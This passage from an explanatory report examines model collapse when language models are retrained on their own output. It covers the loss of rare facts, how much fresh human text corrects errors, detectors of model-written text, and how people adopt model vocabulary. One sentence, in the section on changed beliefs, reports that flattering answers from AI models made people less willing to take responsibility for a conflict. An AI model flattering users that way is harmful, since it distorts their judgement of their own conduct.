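Rarity is also hard to separate from function. Constructions that combine with many different words survived longer, with a correlation of 0.73, so rhetorical questions may have disappeared early because they were uncommon or because they depend on context. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) seems to give a different account, in which surface markers multiply while deep syntax disappears. The two accounts can be compatible, since the patterns that lasted longest in Guo and colleagues' work were simple ones, such as subject-verb-object.

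Guo and colleagues' result for the Zipf exponent is less convincing. The exponent measures how steeply word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest. It dropped from 1.07 to 0.82 for LLaMA-2, which they interpret as a loss of rare words. But a lower exponent means that common words dominate less, so the drop does not by itself show that the vocabulary narrowed.

### Structure that rises and then falls

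Guo and colleagues' most distinctive result is that compositionality rose and then fell. Writing is compositional in this sense if sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, as "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The nurse handed a towel to the patient" do. The score is the correlation, over many pairs of sentences, between the difference in meaning and the difference in structure. LLaMA-2 began at 0.41, rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Human writing scored 0.43. Mistral followed much the same course as LLaMA-2.

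Ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only a decline. Guo and colleagues explain the rise with the theory behind Kirby's alien languages. Retraining first removes exceptions, which makes the language more systematic. If nothing rewards clear communication, it then removes useful distinctions too, as when one label came to stand for everything that moved horizontally.

A simpler explanation for the rise is that the first rounds tidied the source text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another set of chains from 50,000 artificial passages generated by a grammar with no irregular forms. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. They conclude that tidying cannot explain the rise, since these passages had nothing to tidy. But the score rose by only 0.02, compared with 0.06 for natural text, so tidying could still account for much of the original rise. The later fall is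 large in both cases and much better established than the rise.

They also tried three ways of choosing which passages to pass on.

| Passages kept in each round | Compositionality after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.31 |
| A random 70% | 0.33 |
| The best 70%, as scored by a larger model | 0.48 |

The larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, judged whether questions could be answered from a passage, whether the passage's statements were consistent and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Random selection made no detectable difference. Selection by quality kept the score above its starting point and reduced the loss of irregular verb forms from 43% to 15%.

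Guo and colleagues compare this filter to the need to communicate, but it may work for another reason. A larger model has learned things that the smaller ones have not, so its choices bring in information from outside the chain. Guo and colleagues found the same benefit with Flan-T5-XL, an evaluator from a different family of models. The evaluator is therefore unlikely to have merely preferred text like its own, but Flan-T5-XL also brings in outside information.

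Other filters do harm. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, only 5% of the rare words remained after ten rounds, compared with 57% for a random half. Selecting for rare words in the trigram model trained on Darwin preserved 56% of them instead of 20%, but the model predicted human text less accurately than with no filter, because many unusual sentences were wrong. A useful filter therefore has to use more than frequency to distinguish rare truths from rare mistakes.

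In theory, decline is not inevitable. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that a chain of networks trained on generated data can settle into a stable, structured set of data. These linear networks are much simpler than language models, and according to the paper, the theory still has to be extended to nonlinear networks.

Guo and colleagues ran each condition only five times, which is few for such detailed results. They acknowledge that with so few runs, their nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. They measured compositionality only in English, and both models are small and several years old. Lower temperatures and smaller training sets made the peak come earlier, as the theory predicts, but these results don't show when or whether a far larger model would reach it.

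### Forecasting which rare cases will disappear

Retraining a large model ten times to see what it loses is expensive, so a way to forecast the loss would be useful. Le's simulation of drift needs only a list of word counts, but it underestimated how much a pretrained model keeps.

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained a model for one round on each of many small data sets with different numbers of rare examples, and recorded how often it then produced such examples. They used these results to predict what would happen over six rounds. Each training set had 128 examples, some real and some synthetic, and in many tests they added random noise to the synthetic ones. They counted a chain of rounds as a failure if the most typical rare examples fell below half of their original share.

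The method's predicted probability of failure was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten simple models that generated points on a plane. It was off by 16.4 points for the tenth model, whose response to the same kind of data changed from round to round. The method assumes that this response stays fixed.

In a test on small pictures of clothing and accessories, a program still classified more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The added noise had made many of the typical bags less typical, and had also changed other images so that the program labelled them as bags. Anyone who counted only the bags would have missed the loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test language models, but a loss in text could go unnoticed in the same way. A new collection might mention the date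 of the footbridge as often as the old one did, but no longer include 1811 among the answers.

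## How much fresh evidence keeps the loop tied to the world?

A fact that drops out of a model's training text can return if somebody writes it down again. People keep visiting bridges, reading old bills and reporting what they find, so each new collection of text contains some fresh data. In theory, even a small, steady share of fresh data eventually corrects a model. But the correction can be very slow, and the fresh share is smaller than it looks if people's writing imitates the model's.

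### Learners who also look at the world

In Griffiths and Kalish's model, each learner's only evidence is what the previous learner tells them. If learners also have some evidence of their own, they can combine it with their prior before hearing from anyone else, and the resulting belief replaces the prior in the original theorem. If every learner has the same evidence, the chain settles exactly at the belief that one person would reach from the prior and that evidence. This is only approximately true if the evidence differs between learners.

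In the story of the mill and the canal, villagers far down the chain believed in the mill 60% of the time, whether or not there had been one. Suppose every villager also inspects the bridge and notices one feature that correctly indicates its former use 90% of the time. In the long run, they believe in the mill at 87% of the bridges that served one and at 24% of those that served a canal. The prior still matters, since villagers are wrong more often about canals than about mills, but their beliefs now depend on what the bridge was used for.

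The world can influence a chain even when nobody can check whether a statement is true. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that merely seeing which things exist tells a learner nothing about the language. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, dropped this assumption. If the objects around you come in two clear sizes, a language with one word for small things and another for large ones becomes more plausible before you hear anyone speak. Write Q(x) for the probability that a learner comes across a set of objects x. Perfors and Navarro show that the long-run probability of a language h is then approximately

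π(h) = Σ_x P(h | x) Q(x)

This is the average belief of learners who have seen the objects but not yet heard any words. The approximation requires each learner to see a fairly representative sample of objects. A learner who sees none has only the prior, as in the original theorem.

They tested this with made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and brightness, following the procedure of Kirby's alien-language experiment. One version had a large gap in the middle of the size range, another had the gap in brightness, and a third had no gap. After passing through 20 people, the words mostly divided the squares by size in the first version and by brightness in the second. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, these languages matched the expected division at about 0.7 and the other division at less than 0.1. Without a gap, the languages matched neither. Each version had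 only two chains, but the effect was large and consistent. The 2014 journal version has a more cautious title, in which the world "can" shape language.

### What learners need to tell each other

In the long run, villagers who inspect the bridge are right 82% of the time, whether or not they also hear the story. Those who only hear the story are right 52% of the time. After many retellings, the story adds almost nothing to what villagers learn by inspecting the bridge.

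In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) studied the "cultural ratchet", a process by which each generation adds to the knowledge of the last. They found, both in a mathematical analysis and in an experiment, that this depends on what learners pass on. When participants passed on only examples, which looked the same as examples from the world, the chains ended up no better than individuals who learned alone, but when participants could pass on their whole theory, the chains eventually found the right answer.

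In the ideal version of the second case, known as posterior passing, each learner tells the next how probable they consider every hypothesis, and the next learner uses those probabilities as a prior, so all the evidence accumulates. If ten villagers inspect the bridge in turn, each as accurately as before, and pass on their exact odds, the tenth is right 99.9% of the time because their odds reflect all ten inspections.

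Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects that knowledge must be able to accumulate without people communicating their beliefs, because otherwise they could never have acquired the ability to do so. This suggests that posterior passing is not strictly necessary, but it doesn't undermine the finding that posterior passing works much better than unlabelled examples.

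Real conversations fall somewhere in between. Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, asked people which of eight blocks were "blickets". Each participant saw a machine test two, four or six of the blocks, with a 10% chance of error per test. They also saw the previous participant's verdict on all eight, but not how certain that person was. Accuracy improved over the first few generations, but in most conditions it levelled off before people had fully worked out the category.

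In *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) measured how much communication a chain of learners needs. Their simulated learners estimate three probabilities. Each makes one observation, then passes the next learner a compressed version of its belief, limited to a set number of bits (one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). After 20 generations, learners limited to less than about seven bits did worse than the first generation, because a garbled belief acts as a misleading prior. With somewhat more bits, estimates often got worse at first, then improved and levelled off. Above about ten bits, the chain learned almost as well as one with perfect communication. These thresholds depend on the task.

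Prystawski and colleagues also proved that a chain's accuracy has a limit, which depends on how much learners communicate and how much each new observation adds to what they already know. Even perfect communication therefore can't make up for a lack of new observations. A language model's answer of "1821" is like the weaker forms of testimony, because it doesn't show whether it came from a builder's bill or from 30 pages that copied a plaque.

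A chain can preserve a belief without any new observations if the number of examples passed from each generation to the next keeps growing. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved this for learners who choose from a finite list of hypotheses. With a fixed number of examples, every generation has some chance of losing the original hypothesis, so a long enough chain will lose it. That chance falls exponentially with the number of examples. If the number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the generation, the chance of losing the hypothesis in generation *t* can fall as fast as 1/*t*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so with enough examples at the start, the chance of ever losing the hypothesis can be made as small as you like.

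This growth is slow. Going from the tenth learner to the hundredth takes as many extra examples as going from the hundredth to the thousandth. But the method preserves whatever the first learner believed, including errors such as the wrong date for a bridge.

### How quickly fresh text corrects a model

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calculates how quickly fresh text corrects a language model. Let P* be the probabilities with which people would choose each next word if no model influenced them, and let P_t be the model's probabilities in round *t*. Suppose a share λ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh. With unlimited data, the next model matches its training set exactly:

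P_{t+1} = (1 − λ) P* + λ P_t

Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P_{t+1} − P* = λ (P_t − P*)

Each round multiplies the error by λ, so after *t* rounds a fraction λ^t remains. After ten rounds, 0.1% of the original error remains if half the text is fresh, and 35% remains if a tenth is fresh.

Hardt also considers a developer who keeps all earlier data. The pool contains N_t units of text, and the current model matches it. The developer adds *g* units generated by the model, which leave the proportions in the pool unchanged, and *r* fresh units. The new pool of N_{t+1} = N_t + g + r units therefore satisfies

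N_{t+1} P_{t+1} = (N_t + g) P_t + r P*

Dividing by N_{t+1} and subtracting P* gives

P_{t+1} − P* = (1 − r / N_{t+1}) (P_t − P*)

As the pool grows, the same amount of fresh text corrects a smaller part of the error. After many rounds the pool holds about (*r* + *g*)*t* units, so round *t* removes roughly *r* / ((*r* + *g*)*t*) of the remaining error. These reductions compound, so the error shrinks as t^(−r/(r+g)). If half of every addition is fresh and the first pool is as large as each later addition, 34% of the original error remains after ten rounds and 11% after 100.

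Keeping the old data slows the correction because it also keeps the old mistakes, but that does not make it a bad policy. Hardt's formulas assume unlimited data, so they describe how an existing error fades but leave out the loss of rare items through sampling. With unlimited data, a model trained only on its own output would never change.

P* also describes what people write, which may be false. A model that matched human writing perfectly would still usually date the footbridge to 1821.

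### Replacing old data or keeping it

When data is limited, whether developers keep earlier text matters a great deal. In the early experiments on model collapse, each round's output usually replaced the previous training set. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with adding each round's output to all the data collected so far. They showed that accumulating data could prevent collapse in regression and in fitting a bell curve. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that they also ran supporting experiments on a range of language models.

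Linear regression, which fits a straight line to noisy points, shows why. If new data replace the old in each round, every round adds about the same squared error, so after 100 rounds the error is about 100 times that of the first fit. If the data accumulate in equal batches, the *i*-th batch makes up 1/*i* of the pool when it is added and contributes 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first. However many rounds follow, the total stays below 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 times the error of the first fit. *Context Collapse* proves that this difference holds in practically every chain, not just on average.

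Accumulation without fresh data can only limit the damage. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *From Collapse to Improvement* that it cannot make later models better than the first. To improve, a chain needs new information from the world.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also work out what happens when each round uses a new sample of fixed size *n*, part of it fresh. Their model estimates how often each word follows a given context. If R₀ is the first model's average squared error, and λ is again the share of text from the latest model, the error settles at

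R_∞ = R₀ / (1 − λ² (n − 1)/n)

Each round adds the same sampling error and keeps λ² of the previous round's error. With a large sample, the long-run error is 1.3 times the first model's if half of the text is fresh, 5.3 times if a tenth is fresh, and about 50 times if a hundredth is fresh. With no fresh text, the *n*th model's error is *n* times the first's. If the sample grows without limit from round to round, the error eventually falls to zero with any fixed share of fresh text.

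This may help explain an apparent disagreement between two recent papers. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a small, fixed proportion of human data is not enough to prevent collapse, and that more is needed than earlier work implied. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that any fixed share above zero is enough. But in their setup, the developer keeps every sample, so the data set grows without limit, and they ask only whether a fitted bell curve reaches the true one in the end.

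Turgeman and Tirer's result is useful because their learner trains without labels showing which samples are real, as is usual with text from the web. The fresh share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. Their condition is the same as Hardt's. If the fresh data added in each round is measured as a fraction of the whole pool, the sum of these fractions must grow without limit.

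They also found a threshold for how fast the error shrinks. If less than half of each new batch comes from the model, the average squared error of the estimated mean shrinks as fast as it would with only real data, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it shrinks more slowly, and the delay grows without limit as the model's share approaches 100%. Hardt's formula explains the threshold. An old error shrinks as *t*^(−*r*/(*r*+*g*)), so its square shrinks as *t*^(−2*r*/(*r*+*g*)). The squared sampling error of a pool of only real data shrinks as 1/*t*. So the squared old error shrinks more slowly than the squared sampling error once *r* is smaller than *g*, which is when the model supplies more than half of each batch.

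Tests on language models have covered far fewer rounds. In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights on five tasks, replacing up to half of the original examples with model-written ones. When up to 20% of the examples were model-written, performance stayed within 3% of the baseline. Beyond 30%, performance fell by 8% to 15% even in the larger models, and mathematical reasoning declined most.

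These percentages are a poor basis for a general safety limit. Most runs lasted one round, and none lasted more than three. The synthetic examples were also not checked for correctness, so a fall in mathematics performance may reflect training on wrong answers. Du and colleagues report that the models' confidence became unreliable two to three generations before accuracy fell, which is hard to establish in at most three rounds. They also describe Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, although its main experiment used Wikipedia text.

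### When human writing follows the model

All these results count text written by people as fresh evidence, but people can repeat claims that came from models. The date for the footbridge in the schoolteacher's walking guide, for example, came from a model. The calculation below, which is original to this report, adds models' influence on human writing to Hardt's equation.

As before, a share λ of the training set comes directly from the latest model. People write the rest, but their writing follows the model with weight γ. If γ is 0, they write as if the model did not exist, and if γ is 1, they only repeat it. Human text then has the distribution (1 − γ) P* + γ P_t, and the next model becomes

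P_{t+1} = λ P_t + (1 − λ) [(1 − γ) P* + γ P_t]

P* now has a weight of only (1 − λ)(1 − γ), which is the true fresh share. Suppose λ is 0.5 and γ is 0.6. A developer who looked only at authorship would count half of the text as fresh and expect 0.1% of the original error to remain after ten rounds. But only 20% is fresh, and 11% of the error remains. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes 21 rounds instead of seven.

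The table applies the same idea to limited data. The third column uses Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula for a large sample. The last column concerns a fact that would appear once, on average, in a collection of purely human text. If one collection contains the fact *k* times and a share *f* of the next collection is fresh human text, the next collection contains it *f* + (1 − *f*)*k* times on average.

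| True fresh share | Original error left after ten rounds, unlimited data | Long-run squared error, fixed sample size (all fresh = 1) | Collections that lack the rare fact, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3 | 42% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.8 | 56% |
| 10% | 35% | 5.3 | 67% |

Without fresh text, the fact would eventually disappear for good. Fresh text keeps bringing it back, much as mutation restores a lost gene, but only if people continue to discover the fact independently and write about it. If the lock-keeper publishes the date once and nobody else ever looks at the bill, new human writing will not bring the date back.

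Hardt's wider theory covers similar feedback in other systems. If 90% of the clicks on an item depend on where a website displays it and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining still eventually settles on quality. The same holds here as long as γ stays below 1, but the last row of the table shows how much error can remain after ten rounds.

In practice γ varies with the subject (the next section covers evidence on what people take up from models). Someone describing their own kitchen has little reason to consult a model, but someone who needs the date of an old footbridge may have no convenient alternative. So γ is probably highest for facts that are tedious to check. An average over all human writing could look reassuring even if the fresh share for those facts were close to zero.

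### Securing fresh data

The simplest safeguard is an archive of text written before language models became widespread, because both λ and γ are zero for that text. If a developer saved the lock-keeper's page and includes it in every round, sampling can't remove 1811 from the training text. Developers can also check later models' answers against the archive to see whether information that people once wrote down has been lost.

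But an archive won't include the bridge's closure last month, and it has gaps and errors of its own. A single archive also makes up a shrinking share of a growing pool, so it can't meet Hardt's condition for removing an error completely. A developer could instead give it a fixed share of every training set. Turgeman and Tirer cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining on a mix of real and synthetic data is stable if the real share is large enough and the first model is close to the truth. Even then, the model would stay close to a fixed archive, which becomes less useful as the world changes.

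Provenance marks record where a text came from. A developer can label its model's output or add a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a program can detect. These marks could help remove text that people copy directly from a cooperating developer's model, but they do little about γ. For example, the schoolteacher took only four digits from the model's answer, and no watermark could survive in those.

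Detectors try to recognise model-written text without a mark. Bakshi and Chakraborty give a formula for how much an imperfect detector helps. If a share α of the text is human, and the detector wrongly discards a share e₁ of the human text and misses a share e₂ of the model text, the human share of what remains is

α(1 − e₁) / [α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂]

Suppose that half of a collection is human text, and a detector wrongly discards 10% of it and fails to catch 20% of the model text. Filtering raises the human share from 50% to 82%, but shrinks the collection to 55% of its original size. If γ is 0.6, the true fresh share rises from 20% to 33%, and the error left after ten rounds falls from 11% to 2%. So even an imperfect detector can be worth using. But no detector of this kind can raise the fresh share above 1 − γ, here 40%, because it does not remove what people have learned from models.

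Detection also gets harder as models improve. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that even an ideal detector's two error rates must add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance, a measure of how far the model's text differs from human text. Suppose a model writes just like people but has lost the facts found in one document in a thousand. For single documents, the two error rates would add up to at least 99.9%, barely better than the 100% of random guessing. A detector can therefore miss most of the output of a model that has lost only rare knowledge.

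One way around this is to judge many documents together, so that small differences add up. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole collection by the variety of its words, the frequency of its rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It then measures how far these scores are from those of text known to predate widespread AI writing, so the detector depends on an archive. It ranked collections by degree of contamination fairly well, even when the contamination came from unseen model families.

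The evidence that such screening improves later models is weaker. In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, so they could not tell whether removing it would help. Removing more text than the contaminated share risked harm. They tested only English, and their contaminated text did not come from repeated rounds of retraining.

Developers can also get fresh evidence by checking text instead of writing it. Du and colleagues describe STaR, a method that trains a model on its own solutions to mathematical problems but keeps only those with the correct answer. The solutions are synthetic, but the answer key adds information that the model did not supply. Running a program against a set of tests does the same for code. The larger model that chose passages in Guo and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect. There is no comparable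 automatic test for the date of a footbridge, so a developer would need a new source, such as a scan of the builder's bill.

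## Do people take up what models say, and does it return to training data?

How quickly fresh text corrects a model's errors depends on the share of the training set that comes directly from a model (λ) and on how strongly people's own writing follows the model (γ). Studies of people's judgements, speech and web pages give a partial idea of both. Each covers one or two links of the human–model loop, and the evidence is much better for some links than for others.

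### From people to a machine and on to other people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed a small bias from one group of people to a machine and from the machine to another group. They showed 50 participants sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

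Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as "more sad", although only half were. It exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When trained on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", it had a bias of only 3%. When trained on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad". The random answers were unrelated to the faces, so the network's best guess was always the more common answer. Listeners in the story of the mill and the canal did the same when the details were uninformative and they always chose the likelier account.

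Fifty new participants first judged faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over the next 300 trials, they answered, saw the network's answer for the same faces and could then change their own. Their initial answers drifted from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the sixth, and averaged 56.3%. They gave these initial answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

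Other groups saw answers from people, or were wrong about where the answers came from.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Rise in "more sad" answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Network | A person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

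How often participants gave way in a disagreement depended mostly on whether they thought they were dealing with an AI. The bias they learned depended both on the answers they saw and on whether those answers were labelled as coming from an AI. Answers from people were only slightly biased (55% were "more sad"), so participants had less bias to learn from them.

People learned accuracy in the same way. In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that always gave the correct percentage reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points after 30 trials. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by Glickman and Sharot's measures both algorithms had influenced them equally.

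These were snap judgements, and neither the network nor the algorithms were language models. In the experiment on faces, Glickman and Sharot also didn't train a new network on the second group of people's answers, so they didn't test whether the bias would keep growing.

### "Delve" in unscripted speech

The best evidence that language models influence people concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often. The word's use in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, according to figures cited in Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026). But a paper can contain "delve" because a model edited it, even if its author would never use the word.

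In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied conversation because speakers can't paste in a model's sentences. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 English podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. A program trained on human ratings classified the episodes as unscripted based on signs such as hesitations and repetitions.

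They identified the words that ChatGPT favoured by asking GPT models to polish texts from before its release and comparing the results with the originals. They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often podcast speakers would have used each word if ChatGPT had not been released. The estimate for "delve" is a weighted mix of the frequencies of other words whose use had followed a similar course in the six years before the release. They left out the closest synonyms, whose use might have changed along with "delve", and words that the GPT models overused or avoided.

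Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. When Yakura and colleagues ran the same test on 100 comparison words, none departed from its estimate as sharply. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the result for education narrowly missed statistical significance. It was only 9% in a sample from all subjects, and the share fell slightly in sports podcasts.

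The pattern extended to other words, which matters because a single word can come into fashion for many reasons. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. Eight became less common, two of them clearly. The timing also fits, since Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. The main weakness is that they assume ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words, which they acknowledge they cannot guarantee.

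Geng, Chen and colleagues, in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 machine learning papers with 1,000 conference presentations. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", became more common in both. The presentations are weaker evidence than the podcasts, because speakers may prepare a talk from notes that a model has edited.

Yakura and colleagues also tested the influence directly. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

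### Borrowed words and changed beliefs

Someone who starts saying "mug" instead of "cup" hasn't changed their mind about anything. Han (2026) argues in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that people's language can become more alike even if their thinking does not, and that claims about thinking need separate measures of judgement, memory or reasoning. We therefore can't tell from the podcasts whether listeners and speakers also adopted ChatGPT's opinions or factual errors.

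Glickman and Sharot's experiments do measure judgement, and one comes fairly close to measuring a social belief. The researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six portraits. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first and 38% after seeing some of the generated images. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share hardly changed (28% before and 27% after).

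Talking with a model can also affect what people intend to do. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering answers from AI models made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or to repair it.

It is less clear how long such changes last. Yakura and colleagues tested people after three minutes, and Glickman and Sharot leave the question open. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a longer-lasting effect. People who thought their choices in a bargaining game would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even at a cost to themselves, and kept doing so when no AI was involved. But they were trying to teach the AI, so the result shows that a habit can last, not that a belief taken from a model can. In Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment, people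 passed on a machine's strategy for several generations, but they could see that it scored better.

A model's claim can return to training data even if the person who repeated it soon forgets it. The schoolteacher who got the date of the footbridge from a model may not remember it the next day, but 1821 is already in the published guide. Lasting changes in belief matter more for what people write later without a model's help. The experiments on persistence are therefore most useful for understanding style and general attitudes, while the spread of a particular fact depends more on how often people copy an answer without checking it.

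### How much model-written text is in circulation?

Estimates of model-written text in papers and on the web vary widely, partly because researchers count it in different ways. Some use detectors, which classify each document by its style. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) describes another method, which estimates the model-written share of a whole collection without classifying individual documents. It finds the mixture of human and model text that best explains the collection.

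A third method looks for words that appear more often than past trends predict. If trends predict that a word will appear in 2% of abstracts and it appears in 7%, models were probably used to write or edit at least 5% of all abstracts. This is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word.

| Text | Period | Estimated share that models wrote or edited | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
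| Sentences in peer reviews for EMNLP, a language technology conference | 2023 | 16.9% | Best-fitting mixture |
| Abstracts of computer science preprints | January 2024 | 35% | Best-fitting mixture |
| Biomedical abstracts in PubMed | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Unusually common words |
| Full papers from four publishers | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 12%, 36%, 57% | Overlap between distributions |
| Articles in American newspapers | Summer 2025 | About 9% | Detector |
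| Web pages | August 2026 | About 24% | Two detectors, corrected for errors |

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports the figures for peer reviews and PubMed, which come from Liang and colleagues and from Kobak and colleagues. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) includes an overview that gives the figures for preprints and full papers.

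The estimates for 2024 are hard to reconcile. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) puts the share at around 10% of all papers published that year, compared with 36% for the four publishers. The lower figure fits a survey from early 2024, in which 9% of researchers said they frequently used language models to draft, summarise or restyle text. Differences between publishers and fields may explain some of the gap. The rest could depend on how much a model must edit a text before a method detects it, since far more researchers use a model occasionally than frequently.

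Detectors can also disagree about the same text. For one set of 2023 abstracts, the overview lists 7% from one detector and 4% from another. It leaves out a third detector because that detector reported heavy use of language models in papers from before 2022, when hardly anyone was writing with them.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

If researchers know how often a detector is wrong, they can correct for it. Suppose it catches a share *s* of model-written pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones. If models wrote a share *p* of all pages, the detector flags a share

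q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Uncorrected detector counts are least reliable where model-written text is rare. For example, consider a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If models wrote 24% of a collection, it would flag 23%, which is nearly right. If they wrote only 2%, it would flag 6.5%, more than three times the true share.

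Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026 and held in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used labelled texts to estimate how much model writing each detector misses, and pages from before 2022 to estimate how often it flags human writing by mistake. These error rates vary with a page's language, length and type. One detector caught only 15% of the model-written text in a test on several languages, so they used it only for English.

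They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Their 95% interval runs from 22.9% to 24.4%, but the real uncertainty is probably larger, because even after correction, their estimates for 2019 are between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well connected the site is. Very little of the web can have been model-written in 2019, so most of that is probably error that the correction didn't remove.

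The marketing firm Graphite found that the model-written share of new English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. This doesn't necessarily contradict the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues report. They count all the pages in each snapshot, old and new, so the total can keep rising for years while the share among new articles stays level. But a level share doesn't explain why the growth sped up. The difference may come from pages that aren't articles, such as those of small businesses, or from models editing existing pages.

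Model text is most common on the least connected sites, where it appears on 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites. The least connected group includes the sites of small businesses and local organisations, as well as personal pages. The lock-keeper's local history site would belong there, so model text is most common in the part of the web where a developer collecting training data is most likely to find her kind of knowledge.

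None of these percentages directly estimates λ or γ. The web estimates measure whether a person or a model chose the words, regardless of where the content came from. If the lock-keeper had asked a model to polish her page, it would count as model text and still contain the date from the builder's bill. The schoolteacher's guide would count as human writing, although its date came from a model. The loop can therefore carry errors in text that passes as human.

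They also describe what a developer could collect, which may differ from what it uses. Visokay and colleagues call the public web the largest source of text for training language models, and Anthropic lists public internet text among its training material. But the share of model-written text that reaches a model depends on which pages the developer filters out and how heavily it weights the rest. A developer that preferred well-connected sites would take in less than half as much model-written text per page as one that preferred obscure sites. Training on users' conversations would also add wording and opinions that people never published.

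### Writers who try not to sound like a model

People may also start to avoid words that models favor. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below that level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the sample from all subjects. Around the time of the peak, the press and people on social media had begun to treat "delve" as a sign of machine writing.

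Speakers may have started avoiding the word, or they may have heard it less because newer models used it less. When GPT-3.5 Turbo polished scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the originals. The ratio fell to 100 with GPT-4 Turbo, 40 with GPT-4o and 0.7 with GPT-5. Han points out that the models changed at about the same time as public opinion, which makes it impossible to separate the two causes using the podcasts.

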